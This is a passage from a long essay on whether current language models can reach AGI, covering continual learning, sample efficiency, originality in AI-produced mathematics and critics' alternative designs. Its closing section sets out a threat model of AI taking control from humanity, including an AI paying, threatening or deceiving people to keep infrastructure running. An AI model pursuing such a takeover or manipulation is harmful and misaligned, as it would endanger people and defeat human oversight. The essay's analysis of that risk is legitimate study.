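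$$h_t^{(\ell)} = f_\theta^{(\ell)}\left(h_1^{(\ell-1)}, \dots, h_t^{(\ell-1)}\right)$$

Here $h_t^{(\ell)}$ is the model's representation of token $t$ at layer $\ell$, and $\theta$ denotes the weights. Information moves only from lower layers to higher ones. If the model needs 40 layers to work out what an unfamiliar idea means, layer 10 can't use the result, however many pages of explanation are in the context. Each pass through the model therefore has a limited number of consecutive steps for understanding something new.

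Training has no such limit. It repeatedly adjusts the weights,

$$\theta_{n+1} = \theta_n - \eta \nabla L_n(\theta_n)$$

where $L_n$ measures the model's error on the latest examples and $\eta$ sets the size of the adjustment. Each step starts from the result of the previous one, so a million steps can build a million layers of refinement on one another. Afterwards the lowest layers can recognise the new idea immediately, which leaves the higher layers free to build on it.

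Writing notes partly gets around the limit. Each token the model writes is fed back into the lowest layer, so a conclusion from the top layer can influence the lowest one on the next pass. This is how reasoning models carry out long calculations. But a token from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most about 17 bits ($\log_2 100{,}000 \approx 16.6$), whereas the internal state that produced it consists of thousands of numbers. The model must also interpret its notes with the same weights that processed the original material poorly.

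Steven Byrnes builds on this in *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn*. He imagines a program that learns the Atari game Breakout by trial and error, adjusting its weights over a million steps. A second system trains on the full record of the first one's play, from hopeless to expert, and then has its weights frozen. To imitate a player that is still improving, the frozen system would have to reproduce the effect of all those weight changes using only its temporary internal state, which Byrnes considers impossible. By the same reasoning, a model that imitates human writing acquires what people had learned but not their ability to keep learning.

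Byrnes gives a test closer to real work. Suppose someone trained a model on text with every trace of linear algebra removed, then put several linear algebra textbooks in its context. He predicts that it couldn't answer tricky questions that go beyond the books. The concepts in linear algebra only make sense in terms of one another, so almost every sentence is gibberish to a newcomer. A human student would spend weeks on the books, and her brain would change as she read, so her own notes would come to mean more to her. The model would approach the books and its notes afresh at every token.

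One reader replied that a clever model could write explanations suited to its own lower layers. For example, it might describe a matrix in terms it already understands and build on that description. Reinforcement learning could reward the explanations that worked and teach the model to try another when one failed. Byrnes answered that such notes would just be more textbook material, and he doubted that any textbook could convey eigenvectors in a single pass to someone who had never seen a matrix. The reader conceded that current models are bad at this, but pointed out that human progress in linear algebra was also slow and messy. He also doubted that automating AI research would require learning anything so deep, because the field's basic concepts are already in the training data.

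Another reader objected to Byrnes's argument that the limit on consecutive steps comes from the transformer's design and would apply however the model was trained. If so, a fairly small change might remove it, such as letting the lowest layer read the top layer's output from the previous token. Companies also train their models by reinforcement learning, so an argument about imitation can't settle what those models can do. Byrnes admitted that he had been imprecise about this. But he also holds the broader view that no closed system of language models could invent useful new concepts and train them into its own weights.

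Byrnes proposed a cheap experiment that could prove him wrong about imitation. Researchers would record a game-playing program's progress but stop well before it reached its best, train an imitator on the record, and see whether the imitator kept improving past that point. A reader cited published work in which an imitator improved faster than its teacher. Byrnes replied that someone who watches a friend take 20 tries to beat a video-game boss, and then beats it in two, has learned how to beat the boss but not how to learn. The reader agreed that the graph he had relied on didn't show what he had thought.

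The linear algebra experiment would be more informative, but Byrnes knew of nobody who had run it, so most of the evidence is indirect. Byrnes notes that AI companies spend billions of dollars a year on training data, and that models struggle most with unusual private software unlike anything on the internet. The low success rates of agents inside OpenAI fit this too, though ordinary messiness could explain them just as well.

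Changing the weights can cause *catastrophic forgetting*, in which training on new material damages what the model already knew. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* reports some evidence that larger language models forget more. The usual workaround, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), freezes the original weights and trains a small set of extra ones. In February 2026 the Japanese company Sakana AI published Doc-to-LoRA, a method in which a second network reads a document and produces the extra weights immediately, without the usual training. Byrnes doesn't count this as real continual learning. The method weakens the practical distinction between context and weights because it converts context into weights, but that isn't the same as understanding a new subject.

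### Learning from few examples

A child hears fewer than 100 million words by the age of 13, according to an estimate from the BabyLM Challenge, a research competition. Alibaba trained its 2025 Qwen3 models on about 36 trillion tokens, or roughly 27 trillion words, which is 270,000 times as many. Patel puts the gap in sample efficiency at about a million-fold.

The comparison ignores how much more the model learns than any 13-year-old, including dozens of languages and most academic subjects. A fairer test would compare how much text each needs to reach the same level of skill. Abram Demski, an AI safety researcher, points to BabyLM entries that reached roughly the level of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, on a human-sized amount of text. They used changes to the network's design and repeated passes over the same data. Larger models also tend to learn more from each example, and today's models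 are probably still much smaller than the brain by most counts.

Children also learn from more than words. Yann LeCun often points out that a four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, with some two million nerve fibres carrying perhaps one byte a second each from the eyes:

$$16{,}000 \times 3{,}600 \times 2{,}000{,}000 \approx 1.2 \times 10^{14} \text{ bytes}$$

Qwen3's training text comes to $1.4 \times 10^{14}$ bytes at about four bytes per token, so by this measure the child and the model receive similar amounts of data. But much of what children see is repetitive, and children born blind still learn to talk and reason, so visual data can't be the whole explanation.

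Evolution also gives the child a head start. The human genome has about three billion base pairs, which at two bits each is 750 megabytes, far less than the weights of a large language model. That is too little to hold much knowledge about the world, but it could easily hold a better way of learning, which many sceptics think AI lacks.

Poor sample efficiency wouldn't matter much if companies could always compensate with more data. They pay for training once and spread the cost over billions of sessions, so what matters to users is how quickly the model learns *within* a session, and that has improved. Patel replies in the Dwarkesh Podcast essay that some skills can't be practised in bulk. AI has been slow to learn to use computers, even though it's easy to check whether it has ordered the right item from a website. He thinks one reason is that developers can copy a programming task a thousand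 times and let a thousand agents attempt it, but Amazon would block them if they sent a thousand agents through its checkout. Developers could build imitation websites instead, but nobody can build an imitation of a court case, an election or a new company that is accurate enough to practise on, and the real ones take months or years to produce a result.

This seems to me the most serious of the data arguments for knowledge-work AGI, because much senior office work has the same features.

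 A negotiator or a chief executive gets few attempts at anything important, and no two are alike.

Greenblatt draws a different conclusion from the same gap. He estimates that a human brain performs about $3 \times 10^{23}$ operations in a lifetime, and he expected AI companies to soon use $10^{27}$ in a single training run, equivalent to over 3,000 lifetimes. If AI could learn as much as a person from the same amount of computing, those companies could build something vastly superhuman almost at once. He therefore expects AI to automate AI research while still learning less efficiently than people, making up the difference with far more data and practice.

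### Original concepts

In *Do confident short timelines make sense?*, a dialogue with Demski, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen argues that language models reuse understanding that people have already put into text. He calls an idea "originary" if the thinker arrived at it independently, even if someone else had it first. Children mostly work out for themselves what a chair is and then attach the word to the concept, whereas a language model starts with the words, and so with concepts that people have already formed.

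Benson-Tilsen thinks the text that models train on teaches them the results of discovery but mostly not the process. Mathematicians, for example, publish tidy proofs and leave out the false starts, the half-formed ideas and the small instincts about what to drop. They couldn't describe much of this even if they tried.

His case for long timelines also rests on a prior. He argues that general intelligence, like a bridge, won't come together by chance, that it probably needs several algorithmic ideas, and that nobody has shown we have most of them. Demski replied that the same reasoning would make bridges seem a long way off even while engineers were building them. Benson-Tilsen answered that impressive behaviour from language models is weaker evidence than it looks. When a model does something we thought required general intelligence, he argues, we should raise our estimate of the model but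 also conclude that the task needed less general intelligence than we had assumed.

Demski's main reply is that models have a little originality, and that it will grow. He cites an experiment in which a model trained only on the inputs and outputs of an unnamed function could sometimes write out the function's code. Benson-Tilsen thinks this shows only that a model can attach a new name to a concept it already has. Demski finds that reply too convenient, because a critic can always define real creativity as whatever AI hasn't done yet.

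Demski also doubts that much originality is necessary. A model that could draw every conclusion implied by existing human knowledge would answer many questions better than human experts, and might already be dangerous. Models could also take over the laborious parts of AI research and give human researchers more time to think. Benson-Tilsen accepts that this would help somewhat but doubts it would more than double the speed of the research that matters. He thinks most scientists never have the kind of idea needed, and that more time wouldn't change that.

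Benson-Tilsen and Demski agreed that they differ on whether near-term models can represent the important parts of thinking, and whether near-term training data contains enough to teach them. Benson-Tilsen expected that in the next few years language models would not produce many concepts that mathematicians find as interesting as their own, do insightful science independently, or match leading models after training on only ten times as many books as a well-read person finishes by 40. If that person has read 3,000 books of 100,000 words, the training text would be three billion words, about one nine-thousandth of what Qwen3 was trained on. Demski expected that models would have to invent new abstractions as they reasoned to keep improving at proofs. The mathematical results of 2026 are relevant to both forecasts, though a model can prove a theorem without inventing a concept.

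### What the critics would build instead

LeCun's objection is that predicting text doesn't teach a system how the world responds to its actions. He wants AI to learn a *world model*, which predicts the consequences of an action before the system takes it. His proposed design doesn't predict every pixel of a video, because most of the detail is unpredictable and irrelevant. An encoder $E$ first reduces each observation to an abstract summary, and a predictor $P$ learns to forecast the next summary from the current one and the action $a_t$:

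$$\min \; \left\| P(E(x_t), a_t) - E(x_{t+1}) \right\|^2$$

The system can then plan by predicting the results of different sequences of actions and choosing the sequence with the best predicted result. Training needs an extra safeguard to stop the encoder from giving every observation the same summary, which would make predictions perfect but useless. In 2025 Meta trained such a system, V-JEPA 2, on over a million hours of video and about 62 hours of robot recordings. It could then plan simple pick-and-place movements for robot arms in unfamiliar laboratories.

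A paper by Emmanuel Dupoux, LeCun and Jitendra Malik extends this to learning itself. According to The Indian Express' *Why AI systems don't learn on their own*, one part of their proposed system learns by observing, another learns by acting, and a controller decides when to use each. Engineers currently make those decisions.

Critics of LeCun usually reply that models learn more about the world from text than he allows. Researchers found that a small transformer trained only on lists of moves in the board game Othello had formed an internal representation of the board. World models may also matter less for office work than for robots, because much office work consists of text. LeCun's view would look wrong if language models became reliable at planning in unfamiliar physical settings without the kind of training he says they need.

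Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, objects to imitation more fundamentally. He argues that a language model learns to predict what a person would say next but gets no feedback from the world on whether saying it was a good idea. He would build agents that pursue goals and keep learning from the results of their actions for as long as they run. He has said that understanding a squirrel's mind would get us most of the way to understanding a human one.

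Sutton's own research suggests that ordinary deep learning would need changes to support this. His group trained a network on a long series of image-recognition tasks and found that it gradually lost its ability to learn new ones, a separate problem from forgetting old ones. Its accuracy fell from 89% on an early task to 77% on the 2,000th, about what a much simpler linear system achieves. Regularly resetting a few of the least-used units largely prevented the decline. This result is encouraging for Sutton's programme, and for people who think current methods need only small changes.

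Marcus has argued since the 1990s that neural networks generalise poorly to cases unlike their training data. A person who learns a rule can apply it to any example, while a network may have learned only how the rule looks in familiar examples. He would combine networks with symbolic systems, which store facts explicitly and apply rules exactly, as a calculator or database does. Language models now write and run programs to solve problems, which Marcus counts as partial vindication. But AI companies added these tools while keeping the same basic approach, so a hybrid may arrive sooner than his criticism of language models implies.

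Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, stays closest to current methods. In a November 2025 interview with Patel, he compared models to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours but goes on to have a worse career than one who did well after 100 hours. The similarity could explain why models do so well on tests and disappoint at work. Sutskever wants to find out why people generalise better than models, and has kept his ideas largely private.

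Sutskever also said that reinforcement learning yields "a relatively small amount of learning" for the computing it uses, according to *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview*. Scaling it up takes a lot more computing. If a company already uses as much computing for reinforcement learning as for imitation, a tenfold increase in computing for reinforcement learning multiplies the total by $(1 + 10)/2 = 5.5$.

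| Critic | What stays the same | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Sutskever | Deep learning, and probably large-scale training | How well a system generalises from what it learns |
| LeCun | Neural networks with many layers | The system predicts abstract states of the world instead of tokens, and plans with them |
| Sutton | Neural networks, with modified training | Learning comes from the agent's own experience and never stops |
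| Marcus | Neural networks as one component | Explicit symbols, rules and stored facts do part of the work |

None of the four would abandon neural networks. Only Marcus clearly calls for a new paradigm, in the sense of something as different from deep learning as deep learning was from earlier methods, and he would keep deep learning as a part of it.

### Are these gaps only a matter of degree?

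Many AI researchers think ordinary engineering will close the gaps. Demski compares AI research to whack-a-mole with unlimited retries, in which critics identify a weakness, companies work on it, and a failed attempt loses them only time and money. He was impressed by how readily companies had moved from pure imitation to learning from human preferences, and then to reasoning models. Benson-Tilsen replies that fixing one weakness after another can produce a system that does more and more tasks without becoming much more creative.

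Continual learning is the easiest of the gaps to measure, and researchers published several direct tests in 2026. Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*, gave AI systems series of related problems in six fields. In one series, the system answers 40 questions about a database with confusing labels and inconsistent price formats, and scores better if it needs fewer queries. Halfway through, the database changes, so some of what the system has learned becomes wrong. To separate learning from ability, the researchers ran each system with and without its earlier experience and calculated

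$$\text{gain} = \frac{\bar r_{\text{with}} - \bar r_{\text{without}}}{r_{\max} - \bar r_{\text{without}}}$$

where $\bar r$ is the average score and $r_{\max}$ the highest possible one. The best system achieved 25.4% of the possible improvement. It was Claude Sonnet 4.6 with its whole history left in the context. The same model gained 18.2% when it kept a notepad, and ACE, a more elaborate memory system, gained 8.6% at the highest cost of any system. Models often clung to early mistakes even after feedback showed they were wrong.

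These results are stronger evidence against specialised memory tools than against long context. The systems did learn with frozen weights, but they missed about three-quarters of the available improvement.

In *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?*, Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues (2026) directly compared adapting a model's context with adapting its weights. They gave a small open model, Qwen3.5-9B, 109 tasks in four settings, including a code repository and a simulated laboratory. The model attempted each task before learning from it, so any improvement had to come from earlier tasks.

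| How the model learned | Average success |
|---|---|
| No learning | 28.8% |
| Weight changes only, by reinforcement learning | 37.0% |
| Past attempts kept in context only | 49.4% |
| Both | 51.6% |

Putting past attempts in the model's context helped far more than changing its weights, and doing both helped only slightly more than context alone. But with past attempts in context, the model spent less time looking things up, and on database tasks it increasingly submitted answers without running a query first. Adding reinforcement learning restored much of the checking and kept the time savings. Another method, training the model to imitate its own behaviour when given hints, slightly lowered average success when used alone.

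The design favours putting examples in the model's context over training on them, because each series had only 21 to 44 tasks. A model can use a written example immediately, whereas weight changes usually need many examples to have much effect. Patel is concerned with what happens over six months, when the examples no longer fit in the context. The tasks also involved learning the layout of a particular database or program using concepts the model already had, so the results aren't evidence for or against Byrnes's prediction about linear algebra.

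The *Continual Learning Exam* (2026) is closer to office work. Professionals wrote 120 tasks covering 89 occupations. Each task has five assignments that build on one another, and an agent must pass one to reach the next. All the systems had frozen weights but could keep notes. The best, Claude Code with Claude Opus 5, passed 47.7% of the assignments and finished all five in 23.3% of the tasks.

The headline figures make it hard to tell how much the agents learned. An agent that learned nothing but had a 75% chance of passing each assignment it reached would finish all five about 24% of the time ($0.75^5$) and pass about 46% of all assignments, close to the actual result. Learning may have helped while later assignments became harder, or it may not have helped at all. Either way, the score reflects limited ability as well as limited learning.

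Other researchers are changing the model itself. Google's Nested Learning updates different parts of a network at different speeds, so that some adapt quickly while others preserve older knowledge. IBM's *AI inches toward a more human kind of memory* reports that its prototype, Hope, did better than a standard transformer on tests of language and common sense, but Gabe Goodhart, an IBM engineer, says in the piece that the results don't solve forgetting. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* is more optimistic and argues that models that keep learning by updating their weights may be closer than most people assume.

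Even a method that worked well might take time to reach customers. Goodhart notes that businesses trust a model partly because it behaves today as it did yesterday, and a model that kept learning could behave differently for each user. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) argues that the main drawback of continual learning in deployment is the loss of certification, rather than the computing it requires. Safety reviews and test results apply to one exact set of weights and go out of date when the weights change. Companies therefore have a reason to keep weights frozen even if they know how to update them safely, so the lack of continual learning in today's products is only weak evidence that it needs a breakthrough.

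## Do AI's mathematical discoveries show the originality said to be missing?

In 2026 AI systems settled some of the most famous open questions in mathematics and computer science, and in November a mathematician at Anthropic used Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis. These results are a better test than any benchmark of the claim that language models can't form original ideas, because the answers weren't in anything the models had read. They refute the claim as most sceptics stated it. They have not refuted the narrower claim that models can't invent the concepts on which a new field depends, partly because it takes years to find out whether a concept was worth inventing.

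### What sceptics said would change their minds

Some mathematicians doubted that AI could have new ideas. In February 2026, Martin Hairer, a Fields Medalist, said he hadn't seen a plausible example of a language model producing "a genuinely new idea and/or concept" (The Indian Express' *These mathematicians are putting AI to the test* (2026)). Lauren Williams of Harvard thought AI was "not so good at making a creative leap" (Harvard Gazette's *When you do the math, humans still rule* (2026)). Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto had bet against AI writing a paper worthy of a prestigious mathematics journal, but he conceded in 2026 (Be Giant's *Why this prof bet against AI's math skills*).

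In 2025 Tsvi Benson-Tilsen counted poor performance on truly novel tasks as evidence that current designs lack the makings of a strong mind, but he also said that solving an open problem wouldn't impress him much by itself. He thinks mathematics mixes "algebraic" work, which rearranges existing ideas by known rules, with work that requires new concepts, and that a famous problem may need fewer new concepts than people assume. Even a useful new definition might not show originality, because he could write a short script that printed thousands of definitions of the form "a space in which every subset with property P also has property Q", and a few would probably be useful.

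He would have been impressed if an AI had been the first to think of something like a standard notion of curvature. Before concluding that AGI was much closer, he wanted to see a model produce new concepts about as good and as frequent as a human scientist's, in a field that needed them. He later accepted that AI might form a few weak concepts. After AI had solved some minor problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, he said he would be surprised and alarmed if mathematicians began building theories on concepts taken from models' reasoning.

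He set this standard in advance, which partly answers Demski's complaint that critics can keep redefining creativity. But he admits he can't reliably tell beforehand how algebraic a problem is.

### Points one unit apart

Draw $n$ points on a flat surface. How many pairs can be exactly one unit apart? Erdős asked this in 1946 and found that a square grid does well. In a large grid, most points have 16 others at a distance of exactly $\sqrt{65}$, because $65 = 1^2 + 8^2 = 4^2 + 7^2$ and each sum gives eight directions in which to step. Shrink the grid until $\sqrt{65}$ becomes 1, and those points have 16 neighbours at unit distance. Numbers with more such sums give more neighbours, and Erdős's best grids had about

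$$n^{1 + c/\log\log n}$$

pairs, where $c$ is a constant. The extra term in the exponent shrinks towards zero as $n$ grows. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could beat this by a fixed power of $n$.

In May 2026 an unreleased OpenAI model disproved the conjecture by showing that, for some fixed $\varepsilon > 0$, there are arrangements of $n$ points, for arbitrarily large $n$, with at least $n^{1+\varepsilon}$ such pairs. Alon, Bloom and colleagues (2026) simplified the proof and added comments in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture*.

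The construction treats points as numbers. Each grid point $(a, b)$ corresponds to $a + bi$, where $i$ is the square root of $-1$. In richer number systems, each number corresponds to a point with $f$ complex coordinates instead of one, and these points form a grid in a higher-dimensional space. The proof uses systems with a great many "unit steps", meaning grid vectors whose every coordinate has length exactly 1. It takes all the grid points within a fixed distance of the centre, then discards every coordinate but one. Each point becomes a point in the plane, and any two that differed by a unit step are still one unit apart. Counting them gives

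$$\text{points} \le A^f, \qquad \text{pairs} \ge \tfrac{1}{2} B^f$$

where $A$ and $B$ don't depend on $f$. With enough unit steps, $B$ is larger than $A$, so as $f$ grows the number of pairs is at least about $n^{\log B / \log A}$, and that exponent is above 1. In the simplified proof it is above 1 by only about $6 \times 10^{-38}$, but any fixed amount is enough.

Most of the ingredients existed already. A theorem by Golod and Shafarevich supplies the number systems, and the method of finding unit steps resembles an earlier argument by Ellenberg and Venkatesh. The new part was letting $f$ grow. Will Sawin, one of the commentators, explains that people missed this because the natural approach is to pick one richer number system and take larger and larger pieces of it. That only reproduces Erdős's result, so it gives no reason to think that changing the system would help. Another commentator,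 Jacob Tsimerman, had once looked for a counterexample. He thought of increasing $f$, but it seemed a daunting approach that often fails, and he made no progress.

The commentators disagree about how original this was. Arul Shankar read the model's reasoning and found that it spent most of its effort looking for a counterexample, against the consensus of the field. It went through a wide range of ideas quickly, then developed the crucial one methodically. He concludes that AI can have "original ingenious ideas". Melanie Matchett Wood thinks the experts who checked the proof would have found a counterexample if they had spent the same time looking for one. In Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet*, Litt says the model was lucky to hit on a case where experts had missed something.

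Timothy Gowers, another Fields medallist, proposes a way to make the disagreement more precise. He would measure a proof's difficulty by how much help an expert would need to find it, roughly

$$2^k + t$$

where $k$ is the length in bits of the shortest useful series of hints and $t$ is the time the expert then needs. For the unit distance problem, the hints might be to look for a counterexample, to generalise the standard grid, and to try number systems of increasing size. Gowers suspects that the total is fairly short, even after giving extra weight to hints that would surprise an expert.

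By the same formula, each extra bit doubles the number of possible hints to try, so a system that can follow a million times as many leads as a person gains only about 20 bits ($\log_2 10^6 \approx 20$). That could be enough to find one overlooked idea, but probably not a proof that needs several surprising ones. Gowers at first misheard the news and thought AI had *proved* Erdős's conjecture. He spent an evening wondering whether it would soon be all over for mathematicians, and was relieved to learn that AI had found a counterexample instead. A proof would probably have required a major new idea.

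### Unique Games and 3-SAT

Less than five months later, AI produced a proof that seems to contain one. On October 6 OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an internal model that had attempted about 4,000 open problems. Most needed only one prompt, and solutions took about three hours of computing on average, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI*. The model solved or made progress on 372 problems, about 9% of those it tried. Ninety of these were on a list of the 500 top open problems in mathematics, so the model wasn't just solving neglected problems.

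One of the manuscripts proves the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns a colouring puzzle. You have a network of points and a fixed set of colours. For each pair of connected points, a rule determines the second point's colour from the first's. If all the rules are compatible, the puzzle is easy, because you can colour one point, follow the rules through the network, and try another starting colour if you reach a contradiction. According to the conjecture, the puzzle becomes extremely hard if even a few rules conflict. For any small $\varepsilon$, given enough colours, it is NP-hard to distinguish a network in which you could satisfy a fraction $1 - \varepsilon$ of the rules from one in which you could satisfy at most a fraction $\varepsilon$. NP-hard means at least as hard as every problem whose solutions are quick to check.

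Researchers usually prove that a puzzle is hard by finding a way to translate any instance of a known hard problem into an instance of the puzzle. Anyone who could solve the puzzle quickly could then solve the hard problem quickly too. Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked towards a proof for years, said the AI's proof uses a completely new construction, according to *The Mathocalypse*, a post by her husband, Scott Aaronson. Human researchers had already taken the field about halfway in four papers, which *New series of proofs toward proving the Unique Games Conjecture* (2018) describes. But if Moshkovitz is right, the model did more than complete their argument, and this is much closer to the case that had worried Gowers.

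Later that month, AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis. It concerns 3-SAT, in which you have $n$ yes-or-no variables and a list of conditions on three variables each, such as "A is true, or B is false, or C is true". The task is to find values that meet every condition. Trying all the combinations takes $2^n$ attempts. Researchers had found faster methods, but the time still grew exponentially, and the hypothesis said that it always would:

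$$T(n) \ge 2^{\delta n} \quad \text{for some fixed } \delta > 0$$

OpenAI's model found a method that takes only $2^{o(n)}$ steps, where the exponent $o(n)$ becomes negligible compared with $n$ as $n$ grows. The method also counts all the solutions using a modest amount of memory, according to UA.News' *OpenAI presents three claimed scientific results*.

This result makes luck a poor explanation, because two companies' systems reached the answer within weeks of each other, although human experts had missed it since 1999. Anthropic posted its own refutation, and its internal model had found the core algorithm on October 16, ten days before OpenAI's announcement. But the computer scientist Lance Fortnow reported that researchers posted simpler proofs within days, which suggests that a short series of hints would have been enough here too.

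### What automatic checking explains

AI has an advantage in mathematics that it lacks in most other fields, because a proof checker can score its attempts during reinforcement learning. Lean, the checker that AI companies use, accepts a proof only if every step follows by the rules of logic. Sebastien Bubeck of OpenAI says in The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers explain why math is the road to AGI* that mathematics suits AI because its problems are clearly stated and nobody argues about whether an answer is correct. Success in mathematics is therefore weaker evidence of AI's ability in fields such as law or corporate strategy.

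Checking also addresses a fault that once seemed hard to fix. Demski said in 2025 that when he asked models to prove new theorems, their proofs typically contained a basic error that was hard to spot, often because they assumed what they were supposed to prove. The error was even harder to spot in proofs from newer versions. OpenAI has withdrawn three of the 722 manuscripts from October, all from a group without Lean proofs.

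But a checker can only reject a bad proof. It can't supply the idea that a question about points in the plane might have an answer in number theory, and there are far too many possible proofs to try them blindly. The model also wrote its unit distance proof in ordinary mathematical prose, and people checked it. The Jacobian conjecture, which says that a certain kind of polynomial map always has a polynomial inverse, shows that a result can be much easier to check than to find. When AI found a counterexample in July 2026, mathematicians verified it overnight (Fortune (2026)), since the main work is to differentiate some polynomials and find two inputs with the same output. Yet nobody had found a counterexample in decades of trying. Human proofs are just as checkable, and nobody takes that as a sign that mathematicians lack originality.

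Checking matters more to the narrower claim, because no program can tell whether a definition is worth having. OpenAI's model also proved that some quantum field theories of the kind physicists use exist mathematically, which is half of a famous problem about Yang-Mills theory. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that the computer-checked version runs to about a million lines. Five physicists confirmed that this version matches the problem, but said they don't claim to fully understand the 1,147-page proof in ordinary language. The proof could contain several valuable new concepts or none, and Lean's check can't show which.

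### Answering questions and inventing concepts

People posed all of these problems, and in some cases posing the problem was more original than solving it. As a graduate student, Subhash Khot wanted to know how hard it is to colour a network when you have more colours than you need. He realised the key was a different problem, the one with rules about neighbouring colours, and in 2002 he made a conjecture about it. The conjecture led to discoveries about the geometry of foams and the stability of voting systems long before anyone could prove it. The Simons Foundation's *Approximately Hard* uses it to argue that a great conjecture often does more than a theorem to create new theories. AI has proved Khot's conjecture, but no AI has yet posed one that changed a field in this way.

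Most of the work behind a mathematical result can also lie in finding the right definitions. In *The fall of the theorem economy* (2026), the mathematician David Bessis says that the proof of his second-best result took only a few pages once he had set up the preliminaries correctly. An AI given those preliminaries and the statement might well have found the proof, but Bessis had already done the creative part.

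The way people measure progress misses this kind of work. *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) counted AI solutions to problems on well-known lists and found three by August. Nobody can make a similar list of the concepts mathematics is missing, because writing an entry would require already having the concept. Defector's *If AI Can Kill Math, Can It Kill Something More Important?* adds that mathematicians develop new conjectures while struggling with old ones, so a system that settles questions in bulk could use up good problems faster than people replace them.

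The line between solving and inventing isn't sharp, though. *Evaluating mathematical merit* (Guo, 2026) lists a decisive observation or reformulation among the human contributions that deserve credit once AI does the rest. The unit distance proof had already depended on a reformulation that AI found. Long proofs also need new concepts. In formal logic, a definition is only an abbreviation that you could write out in full, but without good abbreviations many proofs become too long to find. For this reason, Demski predicted that models would have to invent abstractions to keep improving at proofs. They have improved enormously, so they probably do form some new concepts, whether or not those concepts are useful for anything else.

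### Prediction inside a framework

Asimov Press' *Designing AI for Disruptive Science* argues that current AI is good at prediction within a framework but can't replace the framework. In the mid-19th century the physician William Farr mapped cholera deaths in London and found that they were more common on low ground, where he thought foul air collected. The low districts were closer to the contaminated Thames, but Farr had organised his data around air. An AI trained on his records might have predicted deaths better than he did without identifying the water as the cause. Similarly, a system trained on electrical and magnetic measurements might have predicted them perfectly without finding Maxwell's equations, which implied the existence of radio waves.

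The 2026 results contradict part of this argument by showing that training on human text didn't limit the models to human beliefs. A system that only predicted what mathematicians think would have tried to prove Erdős's conjecture, and would not have challenged the Exponential Time Hypothesis. Asimov Press also says that Darwin went beyond the framework of his day by borrowing from Lyell's geology and Malthus's economics. Applying number theory to a problem about points in the plane is a smaller step of the same kind.

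However, the models answered existing questions without changing what mathematicians mean by number systems, colouring puzzles or 3-SAT. Darwin's borrowing, by contrast, produced a principle that reorganised biology. The unit distance proof shows that number theory has more to offer geometry than mathematicians had thought, but Thomas Bloom, another of the commentators, notes that it introduces no powerful new geometric tools. Mathematics also can't test the part of the argument about evidence. Farr needed someone to look at the water, and reasoning about his records couldn't have replaced that.

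### Which version of the claim survives

Language models can do more than repackage what people have written. If Moshkovitz's judgment of the Unique Games proof holds up, it's no longer credible that they can't have a good idea that experts lacked, or that they can succeed only where one simple trick was missing. Benson-Tilsen's forecast that AI wouldn't soon do insightful science independently has failed, at least in mathematics.

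His claim about concepts still holds. AI hasn't yet produced new concepts that mathematicians find as interesting and useful as their own, in anything like the numbers that human researchers do. But the evidence for this is thin, because the most impressive proofs are only weeks old and people are still working out what they contain. The value of Khot's conjecture took years to become clear, and so did that of Einstein's relativity, which at first explained the known data no better than a rival theory. Gowers's caution in May was about AI solving problems, and he already expected it to soon become good at building theories, formulating definitions and asking interesting questions.

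Mathematicians can now apply Benson-Tilsen's own test, since they have thousands of pages of AI proofs to search for concepts worth adopting. The mass gap, the other half of the Yang-Mills problem, would be a different test of originality. The existence proof built on techniques that Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s, and the physicist Edward Witten thinks ten people like Balaban would have finished it by the 1990s. Witten sees no comparable starting point for the mass gap and guesses that a solution is "pretty far off". If AI solves it soon, even the surviving claim will be much harder to defend.

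## Does existential danger require more than competence at economic tasks?

Taking control from humanity by force probably requires abilities that most jobs don't. The gap between AI doing most knowledge work and AI threatening humanity's survival would be long only if people had to develop these abilities, and AI that automated AI research might develop them instead. Some routes to catastrophe need no new paradigm, but they lead more easily to survivable disasters than to extinction or permanent loss of control.

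### The argument for a gap

The case that existential danger needs something extra can be set out in four premises:

1. To take permanent control against human resistance, an AI would have to act well in situations absent from its training, invent new technology, and keep power stations, mines and chip factories running without human help.
2. These things require open-ended learning, which means continuing to acquire new skills and concepts from experience when nobody has prepared the lessons.
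3. Current methods, however far companies scale them, produce systems that lack open-ended learning and depend on people for new data and correction.
4. Such systems can't remove this dependence themselves, so people will have to make the breakthrough.

If all four are true, existential-risk-level AI requires a discovery that humans have yet to make. Knowledge-work AGI doesn't, because most office work resembles earlier office work, and people can handle the exceptions. Steven Byrnes holds a similar view. In Shapira's interview *AI Genius Returns To Warn Of "Ruthless Sociopathic AI"*, he contrasts the brain-like AI he fears with today's fairly friendly agents.

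Premise 1 is plausible for a takeover by force, since an AI that killed the electricians before it could replace them would soon lose its power supply. Even the scenario *AI 2027* is consistent with the premise. Pinker (2026), in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, quotes the scenario's ending, in which an AI spends about three months covering prairies and icecaps with factories and solar panels before it kills almost everyone. But an AI might not need to manage entirely without people. Human rulers have always depended on farmers and soldiers who could in principle have stopped work, and an AI that could pay, threaten or deceive enough people might keep the power stations running in the same way.

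The argument depends mostly on premise 2, the need for open-ended learning. People already design weapons, break into computers, manage power grids and run political campaigns for pay. An AI that matched the top experts at all these jobs would be dangerous, unless a conflict with humanity differs from ordinary work in some important way. The best reason to think it differs is that opponents adapt. Last year's invoices resemble this year's, but an army or a security team would look for situations the AI handled badly and create more of them. In 2023 an amateur Go player won 14 of 15 games against a program stronger than any human champion, using a trick that another program had found by probing for weaknesses. The Go program kept losing to the same trick because it couldn't learn from its defeats.

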